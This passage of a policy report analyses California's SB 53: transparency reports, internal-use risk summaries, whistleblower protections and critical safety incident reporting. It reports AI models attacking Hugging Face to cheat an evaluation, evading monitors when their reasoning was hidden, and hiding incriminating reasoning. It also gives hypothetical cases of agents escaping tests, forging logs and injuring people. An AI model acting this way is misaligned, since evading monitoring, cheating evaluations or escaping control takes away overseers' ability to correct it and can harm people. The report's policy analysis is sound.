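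The Act doesn't say whether to compare an updated model with the previous version or with the last version the company reported on. A company might update a model every week without any single update being substantial, and after six months the model could be far more capable than the one in the original report. Only a comparison with the last reported version would catch this.

The Act requires reports only for new and modified models, so a company could probably launch a new product that runs on an unchanged model without a new report. But an agent that works continuously may pose risks that a chatbot running on the same model doesn't. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, though the Act probably didn't require it.

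### Checking Claude Opus 5.5 against the list

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It publishes a summary of the model's system card on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its models. The table compares that summary with the Act's eleven items, assuming the model is above the compute threshold.

| Item in the Act | Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | The summary is on Anthropic's own site |
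| Way for a person to contact the developer | No entry |
| Release date | September 2026, without a day |
| Languages | No entry |
| Types of output | Text, including text-based artifacts, and diagrams |
| Intended uses | Conversation, analysis, coding and creative tasks |
| General restrictions on use | A link to the Usage Policy |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments (large developers) | Unintended behaviour, automated AI research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones |
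| Results (large developers) | Low risk from unintended behaviour; possible significant help with known weapons; below the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons |
| Part played by outside evaluators (large developers) | External testing by METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on AI research |
| Other steps under the framework (large developers) | Safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3, real-time filters, and limits on biology research that could also cause harm |

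Anthropic may give the languages and a contact in the full system card, which the Act accepts as the transparency report, so the two empty entries don't show a breach. They are also the least important items, and the entries on risk need a closer look.

The Act requires assessments that the company made under its frontier AI framework. Anthropic named its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that meets this requirement, but the Opus 5.5 summary presents its results under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate safety policy that predates the Act. The same tests could easily serve both documents. However, the compliance framework also covers cyber offence, and the summary has no result for that. The card that Anthropic published the same month for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does report cyber evaluations, so the full Opus 5.5 card may well do so too. Readers could check compliance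 more easily if Anthropic listed which test satisfied which part of the legally binding framework.

The results are more specific than the Act requires. Anthropic built one internal test from engineering problems that its staff had solved, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could substitute for its research staff would score 85%, and it cites this gap as one reason for placing Opus 5.5 below its threshold for automating AI research.

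The entry on outside evaluators is much less detailed. It has one sentence on METR, an AI safety research organisation that tests models, and doesn't say how long METR had or what access it received. Anthropic also relied on "expert red teaming" (attempts by specialists to expose dangerous abilities or weaknesses) for novel weapons, but the summary doesn't make clear whether those experts were independent. The Act requires companies to report the "extent" of outside involvement, and a company can arguably comply by giving only an evaluator's name and a topic.

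A summary can also leave out a result that a reader would want. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden harmful task without an automated monitor catching it. The Opus 5.5 summary reports that the monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's reasoning. The summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, adds that Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test when its reasoning was hidden from the monitor. Anthropic had a reason to lead with the first result, since its real monitors read the reasoning, but the second shows how much monitoring depends on keeping that reasoning readable.

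### What the state learns about internal use

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Until it does, the public has no right to a transparency report on the model, even if it is the company's most capable. Internal use can still harm outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

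OpenAI changed how it used Astra internally after that attack. It encrypted saved versions of the model and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also required alignment tests before internal use and restricted access at first. OpenAI disclosed some of this in August, but the Act did not require it to publish a report on Astra until the release in September.

The Act partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use." A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing. The Act doesn't define "reasonable" or expressly let the agency reject a schedule. A yearly schedule would be hard to defend because staff could start and finish using a model between two summaries. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 in July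 2026 and its successor in September.

If a company makes no assessment in a quarter, it seems to have nothing to send. The part of its framework on internal use should prevent this, but narrow wording weakens that protection. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", while the Act lists circumvention of oversight as only one example of internal risk. Read literally, OpenAI's wording would leave out an employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen. Its practice may be broader, since the Astra card says that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model with Astra's cyber abilities and autonomy.

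Companies file the summaries through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That page has no figures on filings, and there appear to be none published elsewhere. A company on the default schedule would have owed about three summaries by October 2026, if it had assessments to summarise, but outsiders can't tell whether any company sent them.

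The public may never learn what is in the summaries of internal-use risk. They are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The agency's yearly report only has to cover critical safety incidents. In AGORA's copy of the Act, Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but no similar provision covers the summaries. The Act also expressly allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but doesn't mention the summaries there. It therefore gives officials no clear instructions for responding to a worrying summary.

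Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a summary might describe a weakness in a company's monitoring that a thief or a dishonest employee could exploit. Publishing the number of summaries received each quarter would not reveal such weaknesses, and it would at least show whether companies were filing.

Companies can also choose to publish more. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements, including the confidential summaries, would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It has published a long report on the risk that actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judges that risk "very low but not negligible" and discusses its monitoring and the security of its weights. The report leaves out threats in which people deliberately cause the harm, but it still contains more about the risks of internal use than the Act would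 have required Anthropic to publish.

### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires, so a statement in a chief executive's interview or a company blog post could violate it. A statement in a summary sent to Cal OES presumably could too.

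An accurate figure can still mislead. Suppose a model crosses the danger mark in four of ten runs of a biological test, and the company publishes one of the other six scores as the result. Readers would reach the wrong conclusion about the model. If the company instead says nothing about the test, this rule is harder to apply because there may be no statement to challenge, but the company might have left out a summary that the Act requires.

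The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exception probably covers a company that honestly reports a wrong result from a careful test, but not one that sincerely calls a model harmless without looking at the test results.

Changing an estimate later doesn't make the earlier one a violation. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. If someone challenged its earlier statements, the question would be what Anthropic knew when it made them. (The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies, according to Fortune (2026).)

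### Redactions and what outsiders can check

The redaction rules apply to transparency reports as well as frameworks. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason to redact, but each company decides for itself whether its redactions are allowed, and no agency checks that decision before publication.

Suppose a report names a pathogen that a model could help someone make. The company could delete the name, say that it had removed the name of a biological agent to protect public safety, and keep the original for the required five years. If the Attorney General later sued, the state could seek the original to check whether the deleted words named a pathogen. The Act doesn't say when the five years begin, and it gives neither Cal OES nor the Attorney General an express right to see the original on request.

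The Act's limits on redaction protect readers less than they seem to, because a large developer can often avoid them by writing a shorter summary. If it covers the pathogen test in half a sentence, it hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or, under the five-year rule, keep the full results.

An outsider can check whether a report exists, came out on time and has an entry for each item. Comparing reports can reveal more, as with the 49% result for Opus 5.5. Checking whether the results are true is much harder. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations of Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards in its products, so a customer who repeated them would be testing a different system. The engineering test uses the company's internal problems. Outside evaluators with special access can check the results better, if a company uses them.

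The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". This criticism is strongest for internal use, where the public is not even given transparency. The release reports are more useful, partly because they sometimes contain bad news. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Outsiders can't verify those findings, but they have more reason to believe them than a company's reassurances, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing them.

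## How can employees raise safety concerns?

A company writes its own framework, runs its own tests and summarises its own results, so its employees are most likely to notice when a result is false or missing. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects some of them when they report a danger or a breach of the Act. Large frontier developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

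The new chapter builds on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. This gap is large for AI because few laws specify how safe a model must be.

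### Covered employees and protected reports

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". People who test models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualify, but other cases are less certain, and a court may have to decide them. The Labor Code chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property. A broad reading might therefore cover anyone who works on information security, according to the Institute, while a narrow reading would cover only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk.

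A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. They need reasonable cause to believe this, so they are still protected if they make a reasonable mistake. The danger must still meet the definition of catastrophic risk, so someone who expects a model to kill 40 people can't rely on the first ground.

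The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Journalists and outside researchers aren't on the list, even when the danger is grave. Luskin (2025) says in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

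A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a rule, policy or contract to prevent one. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee in 2024 that people leaving the company would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) objects that SB 53 doesn't mention taking back equity. Still, a contract that took someone's shares for going to the Attorney General would arguably "prevent" disclosure. The chapter doesn't stop a company from threatening to take back equity over public criticism.

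Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can either keep a notice posted in each workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and get an acknowledgement. The company must therefore decide which employees are covered, unless it notifies everyone.

### One hazard, three people

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a model that can guide a novice through making a deadly virus, and the model's filters rarely prevent this. A safety evaluator, an engineer who builds the chat app and a contractor hired to probe the model all see the test results, and each tells the Attorney General.

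| Who reports | The release is dangerous but breaks no law | The release also breaks the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | SB 53 protects the report | SB 53 and section 1102.5 both protect it |
| Product engineer | Probably no protection | Section 1102.5 protects it |
| Contractor | Neither law protects it | Neither law protects it |

A large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, and any employee, including the engineer, may report a violation of law under section 1102.5. The engineer could even report it to Cal OES because it is a government agency, although it isn't on SB 53's own list of recipients. An engineer worried about a hazard therefore has good reason to look for a legal breach as well, such as a transparency report that misleadingly describes the filters as effective.

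The contractor has no such option. The California Department of Industrial Relations describes employees as the class that section 1102.5 protects. Contractors can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, as any member of the public can, but neither law stops the company from ending their contracts in response. The Institute notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety testing, so the person who finds a hazard may be the one with the least protection. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are really an employee. (There is now a proposal to protect contractors and former employees.)

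### Remedies for retaliation

Covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

This second standard is much higher. Suppose an evaluator reports a skipped test in March and the company dismisses her in April. An email shows that her manager was angry about the report, but the company produces two poor performance reviews. She wins if the court thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the company would have dismissed her anyway.

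An employee can also ask for an injunction while her case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. It must consider whether other covered employees would otherwise be afraid to speak up, and its order stays in force during an appeal. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that criticised the bill before it passed, called this a "layoff shield" that could freeze a dismissal for months on hardly any evidence. That seems overstated, since the employee needs some evidence of retaliation for a protected report, and the company can still dismiss her for unrelated conduct. Still, an employee who expects to lose her job has an incentive to file a report first, and the company might then prefer to settle.

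The law is less clear about what money employees can recover if they win a lawsuit. The chapter mentions attorney's fees but not back pay or damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) concludes that employees can get only injunctions and fees, while the Institute for Law & AI expects that whistleblowers can claim damages. The Institute is probably right, because the chapter preserves remedies under all other laws, and Luskin notes that California already lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. She also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so some disputes may never reach a public court.

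The fine for retaliation is small. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million doesn't apply, and the Institute puts the state's penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

### The anonymous channel

Only large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel, although National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says the duty applies to all frontier developers. Covered employees can use the channel to report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53 if they believe in good faith that there is a problem. The ban on retaliation protects them only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute observes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still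 have no claim under the chapter if the company identified and punished them.

The company must send a covered employee who reports anonymously monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken, so the reporting channel has to carry messages both ways. If an employee reports on 5 February that a team skipped a test the company had committed to in its framework, the employee should hear back by 5 March, and again by 5 April if the investigation is still open. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, though the Act doesn't expressly forbid doing so.

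The quarterly briefing makes the reporting channel part of the company's internal governance. Normally a warning about a skipped test would pass through several managers, any of whom could soften or stop it. The Act requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", so a count of reports received and closed would probably not be enough. Directors should see the allegation alongside management's answer, and they can ask why the test didn't happen. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee should also see both, under the company's memorandum with the Attorney General.

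*Out of Control* objected that these briefings would create a paper trail that plaintiffs could use to prove a board knew about a risk. It proposed sending the reports to an audit or ethics committee, which would pass only the important ones to the full board. The briefings would create a paper trail, but that would also give directors a reason to take the warnings seriously. A committee would be a less worrying filter than management, but most directors would still depend on someone else's judgment of what mattered.

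The larger weakness is that the Act requires only a "reasonable" channel and doesn't define the term. Employees may not trust a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive they might want to report. The Institute also warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people may use the channel. The Act doesn't expressly prohibit companies from trying to identify the sender.

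### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles. Newsom's working group had recommended covering all employees and contractors, and the bill he vetoed in 2024 would also have covered advisers and board members. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report.

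Under SB 53, a qualifying employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt. The Public Press is right about who lost protection but wrong that the law protects nobody before harm occurs. It bases that claim partly on the definition of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, but the definition determines which employees qualify, not when they may report. Rosenberg's objection is stronger because it is very hard to estimate whether a new kind of accident would harm 30 people or 300, although the employee needs only reasonable cause for their belief, not proof.

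Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended protecting a narrower group. He argued that if too many people qualified, more might use the protections unfairly against companies, and that AI laboratories had serious concerns about trade secrets. Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "very bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may not break any law. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports, and cover contractors too. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved.

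Gandhi's worry about numbers is reasonable, given how easily an employee can get an injunction. The argument about trade secrets is weaker because the chapter protects reports to authorities and within the company, but not leaks to the press, and these reports are exempt from California's public records law. A contractor who tests a model for biological risks also already knows the secrets in question.

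### What companies have published

SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblower policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who work at frontier AI companies, reports in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its policy, in October 2024, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic later published its own. In January 2026, AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

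OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It applies to contractors and interns as well as employees, and covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm people, with no minimum number of casualties. Staff can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which the company's Compliance team manages. The policy also says that staff may go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and names the Attorney General's hotline as a place to report breaches of SB 53. But AIWI warns that an internal policy may not give anyone a right they can enforce in court.

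In its policy, OpenAI promises less for its reporting channel than SB 53 requires. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or annual notice of employees' rights under SB 53. Compliance decides with subject experts whether to escalate a safety report to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, whereas SB 53 requires directors to see every disclosure from a covered employee. OpenAI may meet these requirements in practice without writing them into the policy. Anyone may use the Integrity Line, and AIWI suggests that OpenAI therefore treats all its employees as covered. However, a company can open a hotline to everyone without accepting that they all have rights under SB 53.

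Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, employees report these to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the report is about that officer. AIWI also says Anthropic was the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system works.

A good policy won't help if employees are afraid to use it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for companies to publish their policies, reports that many of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. AIWI gives no figures, so it's unclear how common these fears are. The notices that SB 53 requires should at least make more employees aware of their rights.

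### Cases so far

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit under the new chapter. The closest case is one that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in June 2026. He claims that xAI fired him for pressing for safety measures on its chatbot Grok, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. But xAI fired him in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so his case has to rest on older California law.

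A more recent dispute could test the new chapter if it reaches court. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

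All three were probably covered employees, but their protection would depend largely on whom they had told about their concerns. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and SB 53 doesn't protect those conversations. Korbak has a more promising argument. According to RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026), he says he repeatedly warned about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. SB 53 would protect those warnings if he gave them to his managers and had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. He would then have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

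There are no official figures yet on how often employees have used the new protections. The Attorney General's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures is due in 2027. It will cover only disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, so concerns that employees raise only within their companies won't appear.

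## What is a critical safety incident, and how must it be reported?

Employees may raise a danger before anything has gone wrong, but their employer usually has to tell the state only after someone has come to harm. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report each "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to Cal OES. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the term covers four kinds of event:

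- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

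The invented cases below fall close to the line on either side.

| Kind of incident | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, which injures a patient | The thief sells the weights to a rival company, and the developer loses $2 billion |
| Catastrophic risk | A model gives a group expert help with making a nerve agent, which seriously injures 60 people | The nerve agent injures the same 60 people, but the model only repeated instructions from a public manual |
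| Loss of control | An agent leaves its test environment and disables a factory's safety system, and a machine crushes a worker's hand | The agent shuts the factory down for a week, and nobody gets hurt |
| Deception | While working on the company's code, an agent forges log entries to hide that it has copied the passwords protecting the weights | The agent does the same in a test that researchers built to see whether it would forge logs |

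### What the conditions mean

Theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to an injury, though one injured person is enough and the injury need not be serious. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would have nothing to report until the stolen copy hurt somebody, and it might never trace an injury back to that copy. The $2 billion loss in the table doesn't make the theft reportable either. Weights are probably property, since the Act includes intangible property, but a catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do one of the listed things, and here a person stole the weights.

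The sale to a rival could count as a critical safety incident under the Labor Code's wider definition, which a court would use to decide which employees the law protects, but the company would not have to report it as one.

The rule on catastrophic risk can be read in two ways. Suppose the nerve agent injures 40 people when it could easily have injured 400. On a narrow reading, the company needn't report, because the Act covers the risk of more than 50 casualties and that risk didn't materialise. On a broad reading, it must report, because the plot posed a catastrophic risk and caused harm. The narrow reading seems more natural, but courts must read the Act liberally, so a cautious company would report. The risk must also have been foreseeable. Read literally, this excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, although the state would probably learn the most from such a disaster.

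The Act doesn't define loss of control, which ordinarily means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, so that the developer no longer directs or contains it. It is unclear how long this must last. If an agent escapes its test environment for four minutes before staff shut it down, the company could argue that it never lost control. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice may injure someone, but a wrong answer alone isn't a loss of control. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a customer's agent that escapes the customer's control, because the Act doesn't specify whose control matters.

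Only the deception rule applies when nobody has come to harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves it out in describing the law as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. It has several conditions, though, and an event must meet all of them:

- The model must deceive its developer. Lying to a customer doesn't count.
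- The deception must serve to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that falsely claims to have finished a coding task deceives its developer but leaves the oversight intact. An agent that openly switches off a monitor defeats the oversight but deceives nobody.
- It must happen outside a test designed to draw out this behaviour. A model that deceives its developer during an ordinary maths test gets no exemption, because the researchers designed that test to measure something else.
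- It must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Act provides no baseline for the comparison, so a company might use its last risk assessment.

The last condition is the most open to dispute. In the forged-log case, the better view is that an agent able and inclined to hide stolen passwords is more dangerous than the company had thought, even if this attempt failed. The company could still argue that the risk hardly changed because its staff caught the agent.

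Legislators added some of the harm conditions late. *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), a California Legislature staff analysis written before the final votes, lists an amendment that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The legislative analysis describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but under the enacted text a company that finds out late still gets the full 15 days. Discovering the event that led to the incident might not start the 15-day period. If a company learns in March that hackers have copied its weights, and in September that the copy has injured someone, the 15 days start in September.

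The Act doesn't define discovery, so it is unclear whether a company has discovered an incident when one engineer knows about it but the legal team doesn't. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company delay its reporting deadline by not telling its lawyers.

Once the developer learns that such an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. This might be the county health department for a poisoning, or the FBI for an attack on a power grid. Under the Act, the developer chooses the authority, which need not be Cal OES.

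The 24-hour limit applies only if more harm is imminent. If an agent killed a factory worker last week and the company has since shut it down for good, only the 15-day limit applies. National Law Review's opening summary wrongly applies the 24-hour limit to any incident involving death or serious injury.

This urgent rule has a large gap because it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. If thieves stole a model and announced that they would use it against a hospital the next day, a warning would be most useful before the attack. But the Act wouldn't require the developer to give one, because nobody would have been hurt yet. Most companies surely would anyway, and other laws might require it.

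The law also leaves unclear whether the urgent warning replaces the report to Cal OES, since the 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. More likely, developers must do both, because otherwise Cal OES could receive the least information about the most dangerous incidents.

The report itself can be very short. Cal OES's reporting system must ask for:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
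- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list doesn't include the cause, the number of people hurt or the company's plan to prevent a repeat. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained in 2025 that the deadline was inflexible because a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. That objection seems weak, because the report is so brief and the company may amend it later. The rule's weakness is that amendment is optional. A company that first reports one injury and then learns of 20 more has no express duty to send the new figure, although the ban on misleading statements gives it some reason to.

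The Act also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. It has no similar clause for less serious incidents with frontier models. A company can still tell Cal OES about a near miss, but its report might become public. The exemption from public records law covers reports of a "critical safety incident", and a near miss generally isn't one, so the company might have to rely on some other exemption.

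Reports from the public could fill some gaps, since a hospital or a hacked company may notice harm before the developer does. However, Cal OES doesn't have to review these reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is testing an agent in June 2026.

On 1 June the agent leaves its test environment and gets into a hospital's pharmacy system. Engineers notice on 3 June and shut it down. The developer has lost control of a frontier model but knows of no injury, so it has nothing to report yet.

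On 10 June the hospital tells the company that the agent changed a prescription and the wrong dose injured a patient. The company has now discovered a critical safety incident, and its report is due by 25 June. The Attorney General might argue that the company should have asked the hospital on 3 June, which would move the deadline to 18 June. The Act doesn't expressly require developers to investigate, but a large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents. If the developer promises there to check promptly on anyone affected, going a week without calling the hospital could break that promise.

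At noon on 12 June, engineers find a second copy of the agent still changing prescriptions. More patients could get a dangerous dose at any moment, so the company has until noon on 13 June to tell an appropriate authority. The report to Cal OES is still due by 25 June. The company can state in it that the agent left a test environment and altered a prescription, and that the incident qualifies as a loss of control causing bodily injury. The company must also decide whether a safety test counts as internal use, a term the Act does not define. If it learns on 2 July that the agent injured two more patients, it may amend the report.

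### What Cal OES has built

Developers and the public file incident reports through the same online portal that accepts the internal-use summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal and describes submissions as confidential. The page gives no examples of reportable incidents and refers readers to the bill's text, so a hospital administrator who suspected an AI model had caused an accident would have to interpret the statutory definition themselves.

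The California Governor's Office (2026) describes the cybersecurity centre as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, so it is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights. For a report about an engineered virus, Cal OES would have to find different experts elsewhere in government.

The agency has few people for this work. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions, in an agency that would have 1,914, and $618,000 a year to handle both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Staff recommended leaving the request open at the hearing on 5 March 2026. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that Cal OES's costs might reach the low millions of dollars a year, plus significant one-time setup costs. Two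 people could probably process a few reports a year, but they would struggle to investigate even one complicated incident without outside help.

Cal OES can't fix problems with the definition on its own. The Act expressly lets it make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules, and gives it no power to lower the threshold or add new kinds of incident.

### Who sees the reports

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain one. The Legislature justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a report might reveal an unfixed flaw in the company's monitoring system. The exemption doesn't stop the company from publishing its own account.

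Cal OES or the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list doesn't include people harmed by an incident or other developers, even those whose models have the same flaw. Cal OES could perhaps pass on a general warning without sharing the report, but the Act doesn't set up a way to do this.

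From 2027, Cal OES must produce anonymised yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) describes these reports as published, but the Act only requires Cal OES to send them to the Legislature and the Governor. The yearly report isn't on the Act's list of exempt records, so the public should be able to request it. Cal OES's duty begins on 1 January 2027, so the first report may come later than that. The Department of Technology, by contrast, must finish its review of the definitions "on or before" that date.

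Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. If Cal OES reviewed two incidents and one had been in the news, most readers could name the company. Removing enough detail to prevent this might leave little more than the number of incidents. A report of no incidents would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that models had injured nobody or that companies had not discovered the injuries.

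### Accepting a federal rule instead

A developer could eventually meet California's incident reporting requirements by following a federal rule. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to follow the designated federal standard declares this intent to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the California Act.

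The designated federal document may be guidance that federal law does not require companies to follow. Once a developer opts in, though, California can treat a breach of it as a violation of state law. The document need not require any report to California, so the state could fail to learn about incidents that it would otherwise hear about. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the document no longer qualifies.

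As of 18 September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the Governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). A proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and three of its four kinds of incident would count even if no harm occurred, according to the online post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. If Congress passed the bill in that form, it would be a strong candidate for designation.

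### Is the threshold too high?

The high threshold spares companies and the state a lot of work. AI agents often do small things that nobody wanted, such as deleting the wrong file or retrying a blocked command. If companies had to report all of these, Cal OES could miss one dangerous event among thousands of trivial ones. It is also easier to establish that an injury happened than that something might have caused one. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to the bill as a whole, saying it made developers spend too much time on hypothetical risks. A duty to report near misses would presumably take up more of that time.

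This is a problem because near misses are often the only warning before a disaster. If one escape in a hundred injured someone, a company's agents could escape 80 times and there would be a 45% chance that nobody was injured and the company had no loss-of-control incident to report. The state would then first learn of the problem when an escape injured someone.

This is also hard to reconcile with the Act's findings, which call for timely reports so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks". A rule that mostly applies only after injuries will also be slow to produce the evidence that Ziosi and colleagues want SB 53 to supply for later policy.

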